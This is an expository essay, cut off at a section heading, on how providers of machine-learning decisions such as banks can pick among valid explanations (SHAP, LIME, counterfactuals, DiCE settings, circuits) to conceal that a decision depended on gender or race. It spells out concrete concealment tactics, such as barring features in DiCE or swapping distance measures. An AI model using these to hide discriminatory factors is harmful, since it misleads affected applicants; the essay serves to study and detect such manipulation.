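# Shaping AI explanations at the explanation stage, without changing the model

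## What a provider can choose when explaining a model

Banks, employers and public agencies use machine-learning models to score applicants, and an applicant who is refused may ask why. Many of these models are too complex for anyone to read a reason from them directly, so the organisation runs a second program, called an explanation method, on the finished model and gives the applicant the output. A single decision usually has several possible explanations, each correct by the standards of the method that produced it. Shaping an explanation at the explanation stage means choosing or producing one that suits the organisation, without changing the model, its training data or the applicant's details.

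*On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with an invented loan case. Bob's bank scores applications with a model whose inputs are income, gender and years worked. The model rejects Alice's application, and she asks why. Bob tells her she would have got the loan with €10,000 more income and two more years of work. Alice finds this reasonable. She gets a raise, reapplies two years later, and the bank accepts her.

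Everything Bob told Alice was true. But he had generated several explanations, and according to another one, she would have got the loan if she had been a man. That explanation changes only one input, and Bob had said he prefers explanations that change as few inputs as possible. He withheld it because it would have shown that the decision depended on gender. Hinns and colleagues call this cherry-picking.

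In the terms of *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou, 2023), Bob is the explanation provider and Alice is the explanation recipient. The provider often owns the model, but a bank, for example, can license its scoring software from someone else. The recipient can also be an examiner who looks into the decision on Alice's behalf.

### The explanations Bob can compute

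A model here is a function that takes Alice's details (her "features") and returns a score, which the bank turns into a yes or a no with a cut-off. A post-hoc explanation comes from probing a trained model that people can't understand by reading it. The alternative is a model simple enough to read, such as a small decision tree.

Feature attribution methods are post-hoc methods that give each feature a number for its share in the output. The best known is SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built on a formula from game theory for dividing a payout among players. SHAP starts from a base value, the model's average output when nothing about the applicant, Alice, is known. It then adds her features one at a time and credits each with the change it causes. Because these credits depend on the order, SHAP averages them over all possible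 orders. The base value and the averaged credits add up exactly to the model's output for Alice.

Most models cannot run with an input such as income left blank, so SHAP fills the gap with values from a set of reference cases. Somebody has to choose the cases in this set, which is called the background dataset.

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, the other widely used attribution method. LIME generates many variants of Alice's application, runs the model on each, and fits a short linear formula to the results, giving more weight to the variants closest to hers. It treats features with large coefficients in that formula as important.

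A counterfactual explanation, like both of Bob's, is instead a set of changes to the input that would have changed the decision. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed the idea for automated decisions and gives the example of a loan refused at an income of £30,000 that the lender would have granted at £45,000. Ideally the changes are as small as possible, but income and years on the job have no common unit, so lenders usually scale them by the spread of their own data. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) gives the example of one lender whose scaling equates a year on the job with $5,000 of income and a competitor whose scaling equates it with $10,000. The two lenders might well give the same applicant different advice, though neither has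 done anything improper.

Finally, Bob can train a surrogate, a simple and readable model that imitates the real one, and show it to Alice. Researchers judge a surrogate by its fidelity, the share of cases on which its answer matches the original's. A surrogate with 95% fidelity gives a different answer from the original for one applicant in twenty, so it may not match the original's decision about Alice.

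### Why there is no correct explanation to recover

Both explanations Bob found can be real reasons, with neither an approximation of the other. Suppose his model approves every man, but approves a woman only if her income and her years of work each clear a threshold. Alice misses the thresholds by €10,000 and two years. This rule fits both explanations.

The share of Alice's refusal that SHAP attributes to gender depends on the reference applicant. If the reference is a man who clears both thresholds and gets the loan, SHAP changes his details into Alice's one at a time, in each of the six possible orders. In four of them, the approval becomes a refusal when gender changes, so gender gets a two-thirds share, and income and years get a sixth each. If the reference is instead a woman who clears both thresholds, gender's share is zero because hers already matches Alice's.

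A provider could also use occlusion, a simpler method that replaces one of Alice's features at a time with the reference value and records whether the output changes. With the male reference, only replacing her gender flips the decision, while with the female reference no single replacement does, so in that case no feature appears to matter.

| Method | Reference applicant | Gender | Income | Years worked |
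|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | Man who clears both thresholds | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| SHAP | Woman who clears both thresholds | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Occlusion | Man who clears both thresholds | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Occlusion | Woman who clears both thresholds | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All four rows are correct. Although the whole rule can be read in a few seconds, it contains no fact about gender's "share" that would make one row right and the others wrong. Gender does matter under the rule, and Bob can avoid mentioning that by choosing the second or fourth row.

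Nobody can check the rule this way with a real model. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) argue in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* that a complicated model generally has no "true internal reason" for a decision, and that even experts who examine its workings could not find a unique one. Every attribution method has to add its own assumptions to produce numbers.

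A provider who uses Shapley values still has to choose what it means for a feature to be absent. Lundberg and Lee proved that, within a broad class of attribution methods, only one way of dividing the credit satisfies three reasonable conditions, among them that the credits add up to the output. But their proof applies only after someone has made that choice. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) describes several versions of the formula that differ on this sort of point. For example, one retrains the model without the missing feature, while another keeps the model and averages over the data.

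*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) shows that eight popular methods, including LIME, occlusion and a common version of SHAP, all fit a simple linear model to the complex one in some neighbourhood of the case. They differ in which neighbourhood they use and how they measure the misfit. The paper also proves that however well an explanation fits in its own neighbourhood, there is always another where it is off by at least the distance between the complex model and the best simple one. If the complex model is itself linear, that distance is zero and the problem disappears. Otherwise, an explanation can only be called the best for a particular neighbourhood. The paper offers a test for weeding out poor methods (a method should recover the model whenever the model is simple enough), but Bob cannot use it to find out which neighbourhood Alice cares about.

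Counterfactuals have a clearer meaning than attributions. *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics* (Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg, 2024) compares attribution methods with the early definitions of computability. Mathematicians proved those definitions equivalent, a good sign that they all captured one idea. Attribution methods give very different results, so they cannot all be capturing one idea of importance. A counterfactual answers a clear question: what would have to change to get a different outcome? But that question can have many true answers, and in Alice's case it had at least two.

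### Valid and still misleading

An explanation is valid if it meets the definition of its method. A counterfactual is valid if the changes would flip the decision, and a set of SHAP values is valid if it follows from the formula and the chosen background dataset. Validity in this sense is useful, as when Alice acted on Bob's explanation and got her loan.

It is also a low bar. Barocas and colleagues point out that a search for the easiest changes tends to skip characteristics nobody can change, such as race, even when the decision largely hinged on them. The applicant may then believe that the outcome was under her control all along. Barocas and colleagues also contrast counterfactuals with the "principal reasons" that US credit law requires lenders to give. The official guidance suggests finding these reasons by looking for the factors on which the applicant falls furthest below the average,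 either of applicants who only just passed or of all applicants. Neither comparison depends on what would have changed the decision. Principal reasons help an applicant understand what counted against her, perhaps so that she can contest it, while counterfactuals help her do better next time. Alice had reason to want both but got only a counterfactual.

*Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) considers every model Bob might be running, given what Alice knows about it. The refusal rules out some of these models, and the explanation may rule out more. Günther and colleagues call the explanation informative only if the remaining models form a less complex family than before. They measure this with Rademacher complexity, which is roughly how well a family of functions can fit random noise. They prove that counterfactuals are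 not informative if the model could be any smooth function, and that SHAP values are not informative if it could be any decision tree. Counterfactuals become informative once there is a limit on how sharply the output can change, and SHAP values do if the tree is shallow.

That strict standard somewhat understates the value of what Alice received. Bob's counterfactual rules out every model that would still refuse her with €10,000 more and two more years, which is the one fact she needs for planning. But the counterfactual is equally consistent with a model that uses gender and one that ignores gender.

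### Where the steering happens

A provider can also get a convenient explanation by acting before the explanation stage. It can retrain the model so that SHAP and LIME make it look harmless while it stays biased, poison the training data, or make tiny changes to the input. Goethals and colleagues set these methods aside, partly because a provider may have no authority over the model or the data. *Adversarial Multiplicity* (Chou, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) describes another method, searching among equally accurate models or editing the parameters of one until it gives the wanted prediction. Unlike Bob, who changes only the explanation, a provider who does this changes the decision itself.

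Goethals and colleagues treat false explanations, and "spam" explanations padded with superfluous features, as a further step beyond choosing among correct ones. If Bob tells Alice that €2,000 more would have been enough, and it would not have been, anyone with access to the model can catch him by entering the altered application. The same check would not catch him choosing among correct explanations, since they would all pass it.

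For the explanation stage proper, Goethals and colleagues list three strategies:

1. Change the technique. If a surrogate model reveals a pattern Bob wants to hide, he can show a chart of the model's average response to income instead. Doing this customer by customer is risky, because a ranked list of features looks nothing like a counterfactual and people may compare notes.
2. Change the parameters or the implementation of one technique. LIME's results depend on how many variants it generates and how fast their weight falls off with distance. DiCE, a program that generates counterfactuals, accepts a list of the features it may alter. With gender off the list, DiCE will never return the explanation Bob held back.
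3. Exploit the randomness in some techniques. LIME draws its variants at random, so Bob can rerun it until he likes the result. SHAP in practice often relies on random sampling as well, and *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) documents reruns on the same model and the same case that disagree even about the most important feature.

Goethals and colleagues also use the third heading for cases where a program such as DiCE returns several counterfactuals at once and the provider picks one. These cases fit loosely, since picking from a list requires no randomness, but they are the closest match to what Bob did.

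A provider can also train a surrogate both to match the real model's answers and to look fair, which goes well beyond selecting from what a standard method produces. It can also edit the output after the method has finished, by dropping a feature from the list, folding gender into a category called "personal circumstances", or replacing a number with vaguer words. Such edits can make the explanation Alice receives much less sound than the computed one, even when the computed one is entirely sound.

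Goethals and colleagues consider only providers who knowingly act in their own interest. Alice cannot tell whether Bob is one of them, because an honest Bob would also have had to choose a method, a distance measure and a reference group, and might have sent her the same letter.

### When a choice of explanations helps

Having many explanations is not bad in itself. Bordt and colleagues (2022) distinguish cooperative settings, where everyone involved wants the same thing, from adversarial ones, where interests conflict. The standard cooperative case is engineers debugging their own model, and another is a company building a skin-cancer detector with the doctors who will use it. In these cases, several explanations help people see the problem from different angles, and nobody gains by hiding the least flattering one. The bank and its customer are in an adversarial setting. She wants to know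 whether she has grounds to challenge the refusal, and the bank, which can foresee the challenge, has an incentive to prefer an explanation that gives her none.

This argument traces the problem to the bank choosing which explanation to send, but it covers only banks' incentives, not how often they act on them. Wachter and colleagues recommend giving people a diverse set of counterfactuals, since the smallest change is not always the most useful one to know about. If Bob had sent Alice all the counterfactuals he generated, the variety would have helped her. Barocas and colleagues add that even a well-meaning lender who sends only one explanation has to guess what is best for the applicant, without knowing whether she could change jobs or needs the money this month.

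Both settings can also occur in a single conversation. Bob's bank earns money if Alice comes back with a higher income and takes the loan, so his explanation served them both. But their interests conflict over whether she should learn about the gender rule.

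## Switching to a different explanation method

Changing the technique, the first strategy on Goethals and colleagues' list, helps a provider only if two reputable methods explain the same decision differently. They can do so even for a one-line formula.

Suppose Bob's bank has a second model, a risk score, and refuses anyone who scores 0.5 or more. The model takes two numbers between 0 and 1, one for missed payments (x₁) and one for debt (x₂), adds them, and caps the result at 1:

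f(x₁, x₂) = min(1, x₁ + x₂)

A new applicant, Carol, has the worst value on both, so she is at the point (1, 1). Her score is 1 and the bank refuses her. To explain this, Bob compares her with a baseline applicant who has a clean record, (0, 0).

The simplest method takes the gradient, which is how fast the score changes when a feature changes slightly. Carol's two numbers add up to 2, well over the cap, so a slight change to either leaves her score at 1, and both gradients are zero. Occlusion also gives zero for both features, because if Bob resets either her missed payments or her debt to 0, the other alone still produces a score of 1.

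Shapley values, the formula behind SHAP, start from the clean record and add Carol's features one at a time. The first feature added raises the score from 0 to 1 and the second adds nothing, so each feature averages 0.5 over the two possible orders. Integrated Gradients, another popular method, also gives each feature 0.5. It moves in a straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) and adds up the slopes for each feature along the way. The score rises over the first half of the line and stays flat over the second.

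A counterfactual has to bring the score below 0.5. Clearing one problem completely doesn't do that, so both numbers must fall, for example to 0.2 each.

| Method | Missed payments | Debt |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 | 0 |
| Occlusion | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley values | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Counterfactual | must fall | must fall |

Bob could truthfully tell Carol that clearing her missed payments would not have changed her score, and that clearing her debt would not have changed it either. She might well conclude that neither counted against her, when they were the only two things that did.

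### Why the answers differ

Han and colleagues' account, in which each attribution method fits a simple linear model to the real one in some neighbourhood of the case, explains Carol's table. The gradient uses only cases infinitely close to hers, and those all lie on the flat part of the score. A related method, SmoothGrad, averages the gradient over random variants of the case. With a tiny spread it reproduces the gradient's zeros. With random noise of standard deviation 1, about 24% of the variants land where the two numbers add up to less than 1, the slope there is 1, and each feature gets 0.24. (Some of those variants have negative debt, which does not bother SmoothGrad.)

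Occlusion and Shapley values both use variants in which each feature is either kept or completely reset. Carol has four such variants, and the score drops only for the clean record, which the Shapley calculation includes and occlusion leaves out. Methods also differ in whether they fit the model's outputs, as LIME and SHAP do, or its slopes, as SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients do.

A second source of disagreement appears even when the real model is linear. Han and colleagues show that the gradient and SmoothGrad then return the model's coefficients, while LIME, SHAP, occlusion and Integrated Gradients return each coefficient multiplied by the applicant's own value. Data scientists often rescale features so that the average is zero. If income has a coefficient of 0.5 and Alice's rescaled income is −1, the first group of methods gives income +0.5 and the second gives it −0.5. Both are right,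 since more income would help her and her below-average income hurts her. The two results look contradictory unless a note identifies which quantity the number represents.

### How much methods disagree on real data

Bordt and colleagues used four methods to explain a model's income prediction for one person in a standard set of US census records. The model used twelve features. One version of SHAP gave a large weight to the first feature, while scores derived from the counterfactual program DiCE ranked the ninth highest. For a person in another income dataset, the SHAP and LIME explanations overlapped enough that Bordt and colleagues let the reader decide whether they are similar. These examples are illustrations and don't show how often such differences occur.

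*Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (Rawal, Delaney and colleagues, 2026) gives a newer example of the same kind, in which a neural network predicted that a patient had diabetes. The gradient ranked a family-history score first, while SHAP ranked glucose first. In SHAP's explanation, body mass index pushed the prediction away from diabetes, but in the LIME and Integrated Gradients explanations it pushed the prediction towards diabetes.

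Two larger studies measured how often explanation methods agree. In *Order in the Court*, Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2021) trained two kinds of language model on five text datasets and explained 500 test cases from each with LIME, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT (a method that compares each neuron's activity with a reference) and two members of the SHAP family. Each method ranks the words of a text by importance. They compared the rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. The average between methods was 0.27, excluding pairs that share most of their algorithm. This means that two methods agree on which of two words is more important about 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

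The average combines very different values of tau, 0.43 for the BiLSTM, an older and simpler design, and 0.11 for DistilBERT, a small transformer. When DistilBERT judged whether two questions mean the same thing, the rankings from LIME and DeepLIFT were essentially unrelated (0.003).

Neely and colleagues warn that this disagreement doesn't prove the methods are bad. The sentiment of a film review usually depends on a few words, and nobody could say how to rank the rest by importance. A measure that counts every pair of words therefore overstates the disagreement for a reader who only wants the main reasons.

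Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, began by asking 25 data scientists at US technology and finance companies what they would count as disagreement. Nearly all (24) said they don't compare the raw numbers, because LIME's and SHAP's are on different scales. They look at which features come out on top, in what order, and whether each counts for or against. Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into measures that compare the k most important features in two explanations:

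- Feature agreement is the share of the k features that appear in both lists.
- Rank agreement is the share that appear in both lists at the same position.
- Sign agreement is the share that appear in both lists and push the decision in the same direction.

Suppose one method lists income (against), debt (against) and age (for) as the top three factors in a refusal, and another lists income (against), age (against) and debt (against). Feature agreement is 1, sign agreement is two thirds, and rank agreement is one third.

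They then compared six methods on four datasets covering criminal defendants, loan applicants, news articles and photographs. For methods that rely on random sampling, they increased the sample size until the explanations stopped changing much, or used far more samples than recommended, so most of the disagreement they found comes from differences between the methods, not from chance.

The defendants' data come from COMPAS, a commercial tool that rates the risk of reoffending, and have only seven features. Any two methods therefore have a feature agreement of 1 on the top seven, as noted in the paper's appendix, so that score is no evidence of real agreement. The main results use the top five, where chance agreement is still high. Two sets of five picked at random from seven features share at least three, and would score 0.71 on average. Rank agreement is more informative because its chance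 level is only 0.14, and it fell as the list got longer. For the neural network trained on this dataset, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders for several defendants.

Disagreement was stronger on the loan data, which have twenty features, and even stronger on news articles, where rank agreement on the top eleven words was mostly below 0.1. It was at least as strong for neural networks as for logistic regression. The gradient consistently agreed with SmoothGrad, and Integrated Gradients consistently agreed with a method that multiplies the gradient by the input, but the two pairs disagreed strongly with each other, which fits the split Han and colleagues derived. On photographs, LIME and SHAP shared 95% of their top regions.

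*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) argues that disagreement between explanation methods is informative only when they share a baseline and the other ingredients of the calculation. A gradient and a SHAP value are different quantities, so it would be strange if they matched. This seems right as a point about measurement, and it gives Bob an honest defence of either method. Bordt and colleagues anticipate the objection and reply that the difference between the quantities is their point. Alice asked why the bank refused her, and she is unlikely to know that there were several quantities to choose from.

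### How data scientists settle it

In Krishna and colleagues' interviews, 22 of the 25 data scientists almost always ran more than one explanation method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods' explanations disagree.

A separate online study examined how people respond to such disagreement. Its 25 participants, about half from universities and half from industry, each saw five pairs of explanations of COMPAS predictions. For each pair of methods, the researchers had picked the defendant on whom the two rankings agreed best. Even so, participants answered 68% of the time that the explanations mostly or completely disagreed. When a disagreement involved SHAP, they chose SHAP about two thirds of the time. Their main reasons were that one method had better theory or a more recent paper behind it, that one explanation matched their intuition, or that LIME and SHAP are the right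 tools for tabular data.

Of the 19 participants who answered questions about their own work, 14 had encountered disagreement between explanations. Seven of the 14 relied on personal rules of thumb, such as choosing a favourite algorithm or one with good documentation. Five had no way to resolve the disagreement, and two suggested measuring which explanation was more faithful to the model. The paper's headline figure, that 86% of responses showed arbitrary heuristics or no method, refers to 12 of these 14 people. The sample is small and self-reported, though I know of no reason to think banks' data teams are much stricter.

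Habits like these can hide a deliberate choice. Someone could run six methods, keep the one that left gender out, and say that SHAP is the usual tool for tabular data. Because there is no accepted procedure for choosing a method, no broken rule would expose them. Choosing by intuition can also hide a problem unintentionally. One participant noticed that multiplying the gradient by the input gave weight only to age and race, and took this as a possible sign of biased data. Participants chose that method in only 7% of disagreements. An analyst who is sure that the model ignores race may dismiss such a result as an error.

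Measuring faithfulness does not settle which method to use either, because the provider also picks the measure. Han and colleagues tested methods by altering the features each had ranked lowest and checking how little the prediction moved. When they set those features to zero, LIME, SHAP, occlusion and Integrated Gradients did best. When they added a little random noise, the gradient and SmoothGrad did best. Rawal and colleagues propose a score that avoids altered inputs by using similar real cases to check how well the top-ranked features alone predict the model's output. They report that it caught every attempt to fool explanation methods with a doctored model, which is a different tactic from choosing among methods for an undoctored one.

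### Explanations from inside the network

All the methods so far are based on how outputs respond to inputs. Mechanistic interpretability instead aims to identify which parts of a neural network compute what, and a provider with full access to the network might hope to find a single true explanation this way. A common goal is to find a circuit, a small part of the network that reproduces some behaviour by itself.

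Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested this on networks small enough to search exhaustively. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They found 85 circuits that did this perfectly. On average, each circuit had 536 consistent readings of which logical operation each neuron performs. Working in the other direction, they looked for two candidate algorithms inside the network and found both, in 159 places altogether. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000. It fell when the network had to learn several tasks at once.

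Méloux and colleagues used toy networks and say that the result may not carry over to large language models, but later work suggests that some of it does. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that several circuits with little overlap can reproduce the same behaviour. The number of possible circuits grows so fast with the size of the network that some very different ones must produce nearly the same output. If the model clearly prefers one answer, the small differences in output don't change it.

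In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) tested three pretrained language models of one to two billion parameters on two-step questions, such as going from the Eiffel Tower to France to Paris. Overwriting 12 chosen neurons usually made the model prefer the intermediate answer, France in this example. Yavuz then tried all 4,096 subsets of the 12. For some questions, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the preference alone. This was true for 3 of the 10 questions where overwriting all 12 had worked in one model, 7 of 10 in another and 7 of 8 in the third. It was rarer when the model was confident of its original answer.

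*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) is the study closest to a provider's situation. The study searched GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model, for circuits that perform one task, working out who receives something in a sentence like "Mary and John went out, and John gave the keys to". Mahale ran the search with thousands of combinations of settings, all taken from published code, and used a fixed rule to turn each circuit into a statement of the kind a company might file with a regulator. About 48% of the statements placed the behaviour mainly in the network's early layers and 44% in its late layers. Two statements picked at random differed 73% of the time. Much of this disagreement came from differences in circuit size, but when size was held fixed and left out of the statements, 27% of pairs still named different layers.

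*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found circuits in models of up to 1.4 billion parameters that differed in structure but were functionally interchangeable. Choosing between such circuits would change little besides the diagram. Mahale's circuits, however, got different examples right. One model and one task are not enough to show which situation is typical.

### The limits of switching

If a bank uses one explanation method for every customer, it avoids the changes of format that would reveal switching, but it gives up control over individual letters. A method that keeps gender out of Alice's explanation may list it first in someone else's.

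It can also switch between methods whose output looks the same. Neely and colleagues compared two SHAP variants and found an average tau of only 0.28 between them, yet either could be described as "SHAP" in a letter. The same switch is possible between counterfactual programs. Goethals and colleagues ran several on one refused applicant from an Australian credit dataset. One changed only the entry for a bank account, another changed only the entry for other investments, and a third changed all fourteen features, including sex, which none of the others changed.

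Leaving sex out of that explanation was easy, but nothing in the example suggests that the model relied on it. The agreement studies don't show that a provider can hide a feature the model relies on, either. Low agreement means that the lists differ somewhere, but the feature a provider wants to hide may still rank first in all of them. In Carol's case, Bob could hide both missed payments and debt by using the gradient, but no method in the table hides only one of them.

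However, averages over pairs of methods could understate what a determined provider can do, since it needs only one of many methods to suit it in a given case. A direct test would take the applicants for whom one method ranks a sensitive feature near the top and count those for whom another standard method leaves it out. Feature agreement and rank correlation don't measure this. For counterfactuals, a comparison of twelve methods on 40 datasets comes much closer to such a test.

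## Choosing which counterfactual to return

An attribution method scores every feature, so a full list of scores includes gender even if its score is small. A counterfactual mentions only the features it changes. Brughmans, Melis and Martens (2024) argue in *Disagreement amongst counterfactual explanations* that this makes counterfactuals easier to abuse. Bob can send Alice a counterfactual that omits gender, and because following it does lead to approval, she will probably accept it as the reason she was refused.

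### How the search works

Wachter and colleagues treat finding a counterfactual as a minimisation problem. Write x for Alice's application, f for the model and y′ for the score she needs. A program looks for the altered application x′ that makes this sum as small as possible:

λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first part is large when the altered application scores far from y′. The second part, the distance d, is large when the altered application differs a lot from Alice's. The program keeps raising λ, which sets the balance between the two, until the score is close enough to y′.

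Every application the model accepts is a valid counterfactual for Alice, even a 60-year-old surgeon's, so she has a vast number of them. The distance measure determines which one ranks first.

Wachter and colleagues show how much it matters with a small neural network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade average (GPA), their score on the law school entrance exam (LSAT) and their race. They asked what would have to change for a student's predicted grade to be average. For a Black student with a GPA of 3.3 and an LSAT score of 28, three distances gave these answers:

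| Distance | GPA | LSAT | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared differences in raw units | 5.3 | 28.9 | White |
| Squared differences, scaled by the spread of each feature | 3.4 | 33.4 | White |
| Absolute differences, scaled by the spread of each feature | 3.3 | 33.5 | White |

The first distance treats one GPA point as equal to one LSAT point, so it gives a counterfactual with an impossible GPA. The other two give counterfactuals with a higher LSAT score.

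Race changes in all three rows only because of how Wachter and colleagues handled it. Race is 0 or 1 in this dataset, but their search had returned values such as −0.3, so they ran it twice, once with race held at each value, and kept the closer counterfactual. The discarded run for this student, if it reached the target, left race unchanged and must have raised the student's grades or test scores instead. A law school that preferred that run would have had a valid explanation that did not mention race.

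Besides closeness, or proximity, candidates can be ranked by sparsity, which favours changing as few features as possible, or by plausibility, which favours altered applications that resemble real ones. Hinns and colleagues give an example in which proximity and sparsity favour different candidates. A 25-year-old earning €25,000 would get a loan at 35 with an income of €65,000, at 60 with €80,000, or at 70 with no raise. The last option is the sparsest, since only age changes, and the first is the closest. Waiting 45 years for a loan is impractical, but a plausibility check might not remove that option, because a 70-year-old earning €25,000 is an ordinary applicant.

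A bank that commits to both proximity and plausibility still has to choose how to combine them. In *Achieving Diversity in Counterfactual Explanations*, Laugel, Jeyasothy and colleagues (2023) took one case from each of two datasets and searched for counterfactuals using only those two criteria. They tried several combinations found in the literature, such as a weighted sum, the closest of the plausible candidates, and the most plausible of the close ones. The resulting counterfactuals were in quite different parts of the data. This illustrates the problem, but one case per dataset can't show how common it is. Laugel and colleagues add that papers on counterfactual methods usually justify their criteria but rarely the way they combine them.

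### Picking from DiCE's list, or shortening it

A provider that wants a different counterfactual can switch algorithms, as in the previous section, or stay with one that returns several.

DiCE is the best-known program of this kind. Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019) designed it to help applicants, and describe it in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*. It searches for a set of counterfactuals at once and adds a reward for variety to the usual sum. For two counterfactuals a distance d apart, the reward is 1 − 1/(1 + d)², which is 0 if they are identical, 0.75 at distance 1, and close to 1 when they are far apart. Mothilal and colleagues reason that a varied set is more likely to contain something the applicant can do. But DiCE gives the set to the provider, who decides how much of it the applicant sees.

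DiCE's *Generating counterfactual explanations with any ML model*, a tutorial for programmers, happens to contain a good example. A model predicts from census data whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. One of the people in the tutorial is a married man of 31 who works 60 hours a week in sales and whose race is recorded as "Other". The model predicts a high income. Asked for four changes that would turn this into a low one, DiCE returned:

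- race changed to White, and 31 hours a week;
- 11 hours a week;
- race changed to White, and nothing else;
- age 79, and single.

All four are valid. A provider who would rather not discuss race can send the second.

The provider can also keep race out of the counterfactuals altogether by limiting which features DiCE may alter. The setting for this, features_to_vary, is "all" by default, according to DiCE's reference pages. The tutorial sets it to type of employer, education, occupation and weekly hours. DiCE then returned four new counterfactuals for the same man, none involving race. One was a 6-hour week, and another was a government job with a 3-hour week.

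The tutorial repeats the exercise with a version of DiCE that picks the nearest real people from the data. With no restriction on which features could change, the four answers were turning 32, taking a blue-collar job, being White, and having a different degree and job. When race, gender and marital status could not change, three of those answers stayed the same and a new one replaced the answer about race. Someone who saw only the second set would have no reason to think that an answer about race had been left out.

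The example shows that race influenced this prediction and that one line of code removed the evidence. It doesn't show that the model relies heavily on race. The man's prediction also flips if he is one year older, so he must be very close to the cut-off, where almost any small influence is enough to flip it.

That line also affects a second kind of explanation DiCE can produce, which ranks features by how often they change across the counterfactuals it generates. According to the introductory guide to DiCE, restricting the search changes these scores. A feature that never changes gets the lowest possible score, so if a bank bars gender from the search, gender will appear not to matter in the ranking.

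Restricting the search can leave the provider with few counterfactuals to send. The tutorial's other person is a single 27-year-old man in a blue-collar job, with a low predicted income. The version that uses real people found four counterfactuals for him, and he was married in all of them. When marital status could not be changed, it found only one.

### When a choice counts as cherry-picking

Every provider who sends one counterfactual has chosen it somehow, so cherry-picking needs a definition that separates it from ordinary choice. Hinns and colleagues start from what they call the explanation specification, the full recipe that the provider uses. It has three parts:

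- the models that the provider considers (usually just one);
- the explanation methods it considers, where each random seed of a method counts as a separate method;
- a utility function u(x, e), which scores how good explanation e is for applicant x.

Running every method on every model gives a set of explanations for the applicant, called the admissible set. The provider ranks these explanations by utility, with a fixed rule for breaking ties. An explanation is cherry-picked if its rank is greater than 1.

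In their worked example, a bank refuses a loan to a 30-year-old woman who earns €25,000 in a temporary job. The bank's admissible set contains five counterfactuals. The utility is sparsity, so counterfactuals with fewer changes are better, and ties go to the lower-numbered one.

| Candidate | Income | Gender | Job | Age | Features changed | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant | €25,000 | F | Temporary | 30 | | |
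| e1 | €28,000 | M | Temporary | 30 | 2 | 1 |
| e2 | €30,000 | F | Permanent | 35 | 3 | 2 |
| e3 | €26,000 | F | Permanent | 31 | 3 | 3 |
| e4 | €35,000 | M | Temporary | 32 | 3 | 4 |
| e5 | €30,000 | M | Permanent | 35 | 4 | 5 |

By its own rule the bank should send e1, which would tell her that she needed €3,000 more and to be a man. Only e2 and e3 leave gender alone, so a bank that wants to hide the role of gender will send one of those, and either would be cherry-picked. (The paper's text has the bank choose e4, but e4 changes gender.)

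Suppose the bank has looked at the five candidates and wants to send e3 without breaking its rule. It can change the rule from sparsity to proximity, which is just as respectable, and claim to have used proximity all along. Hinns and colleagues show what happens if it does. They rescale income and age so that the lowest value in the table becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1, and they count a change of gender or job type as 1. The distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, which for e3 is √(0.1² + 1² + 0.2²) = 1.025.

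| Candidate | Income | Gender | Job | Age | Distance | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| e1 | 0.3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.044 | 2 |
| e2 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.500 | 4 |
| e3 | 0.1 | 0 | 1 | 0.2 | 1.025 | 1 |
| e4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.4 | 1.470 | 3 |
| e5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.803 | 5 |

The woman learns that €1,000 more, a permanent job and being a year older would have been enough, and e3 now officially counts as the best explanation. Hinns and colleagues call this omittance because the bank does not disclose the criterion it actually used.

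The new ranking depends on details that few people would question, because any of the options would look reasonable in the bank's documentation. The gap between e3 and e1 is only 0.019. If the bank adds up the changes without squaring them first, e1 and e3 tie at 1.3, and the tie-breaking rule decides which ranks first. The ranking also depends on the scaling. The table uses the range of income and age among these six rows, but a bank might use the range among all its customers. If their ages span 60 years and their incomes span €100,000, e3 stays ahead, but if their incomes span €200,000, e1 ranks first again.

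The definition has a gap that matters more for Bob. It assumes that the specification is sound and that the provider fixed it without regard to the results, and Hinns and colleagues say they don't address whether a specification is fair. Suppose the bank writes "never change gender" into its procedure before it sees any applicants, for example through DiCE's setting. The admissible set then contains only e2 and e3. They tie on sparsity, e2 wins the tie, and the bank sends it. This isn't cherry-picking under the definition, but the woman still doesn't find out about gender.

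Hinns and colleagues note that barring a feature gives the program a smaller space to search, so with the same computing budget it may return counterfactuals that score better on the usual measures. The later section on detection discusses whether an outsider could notice the missing feature.

### How often a provider can leave a feature out

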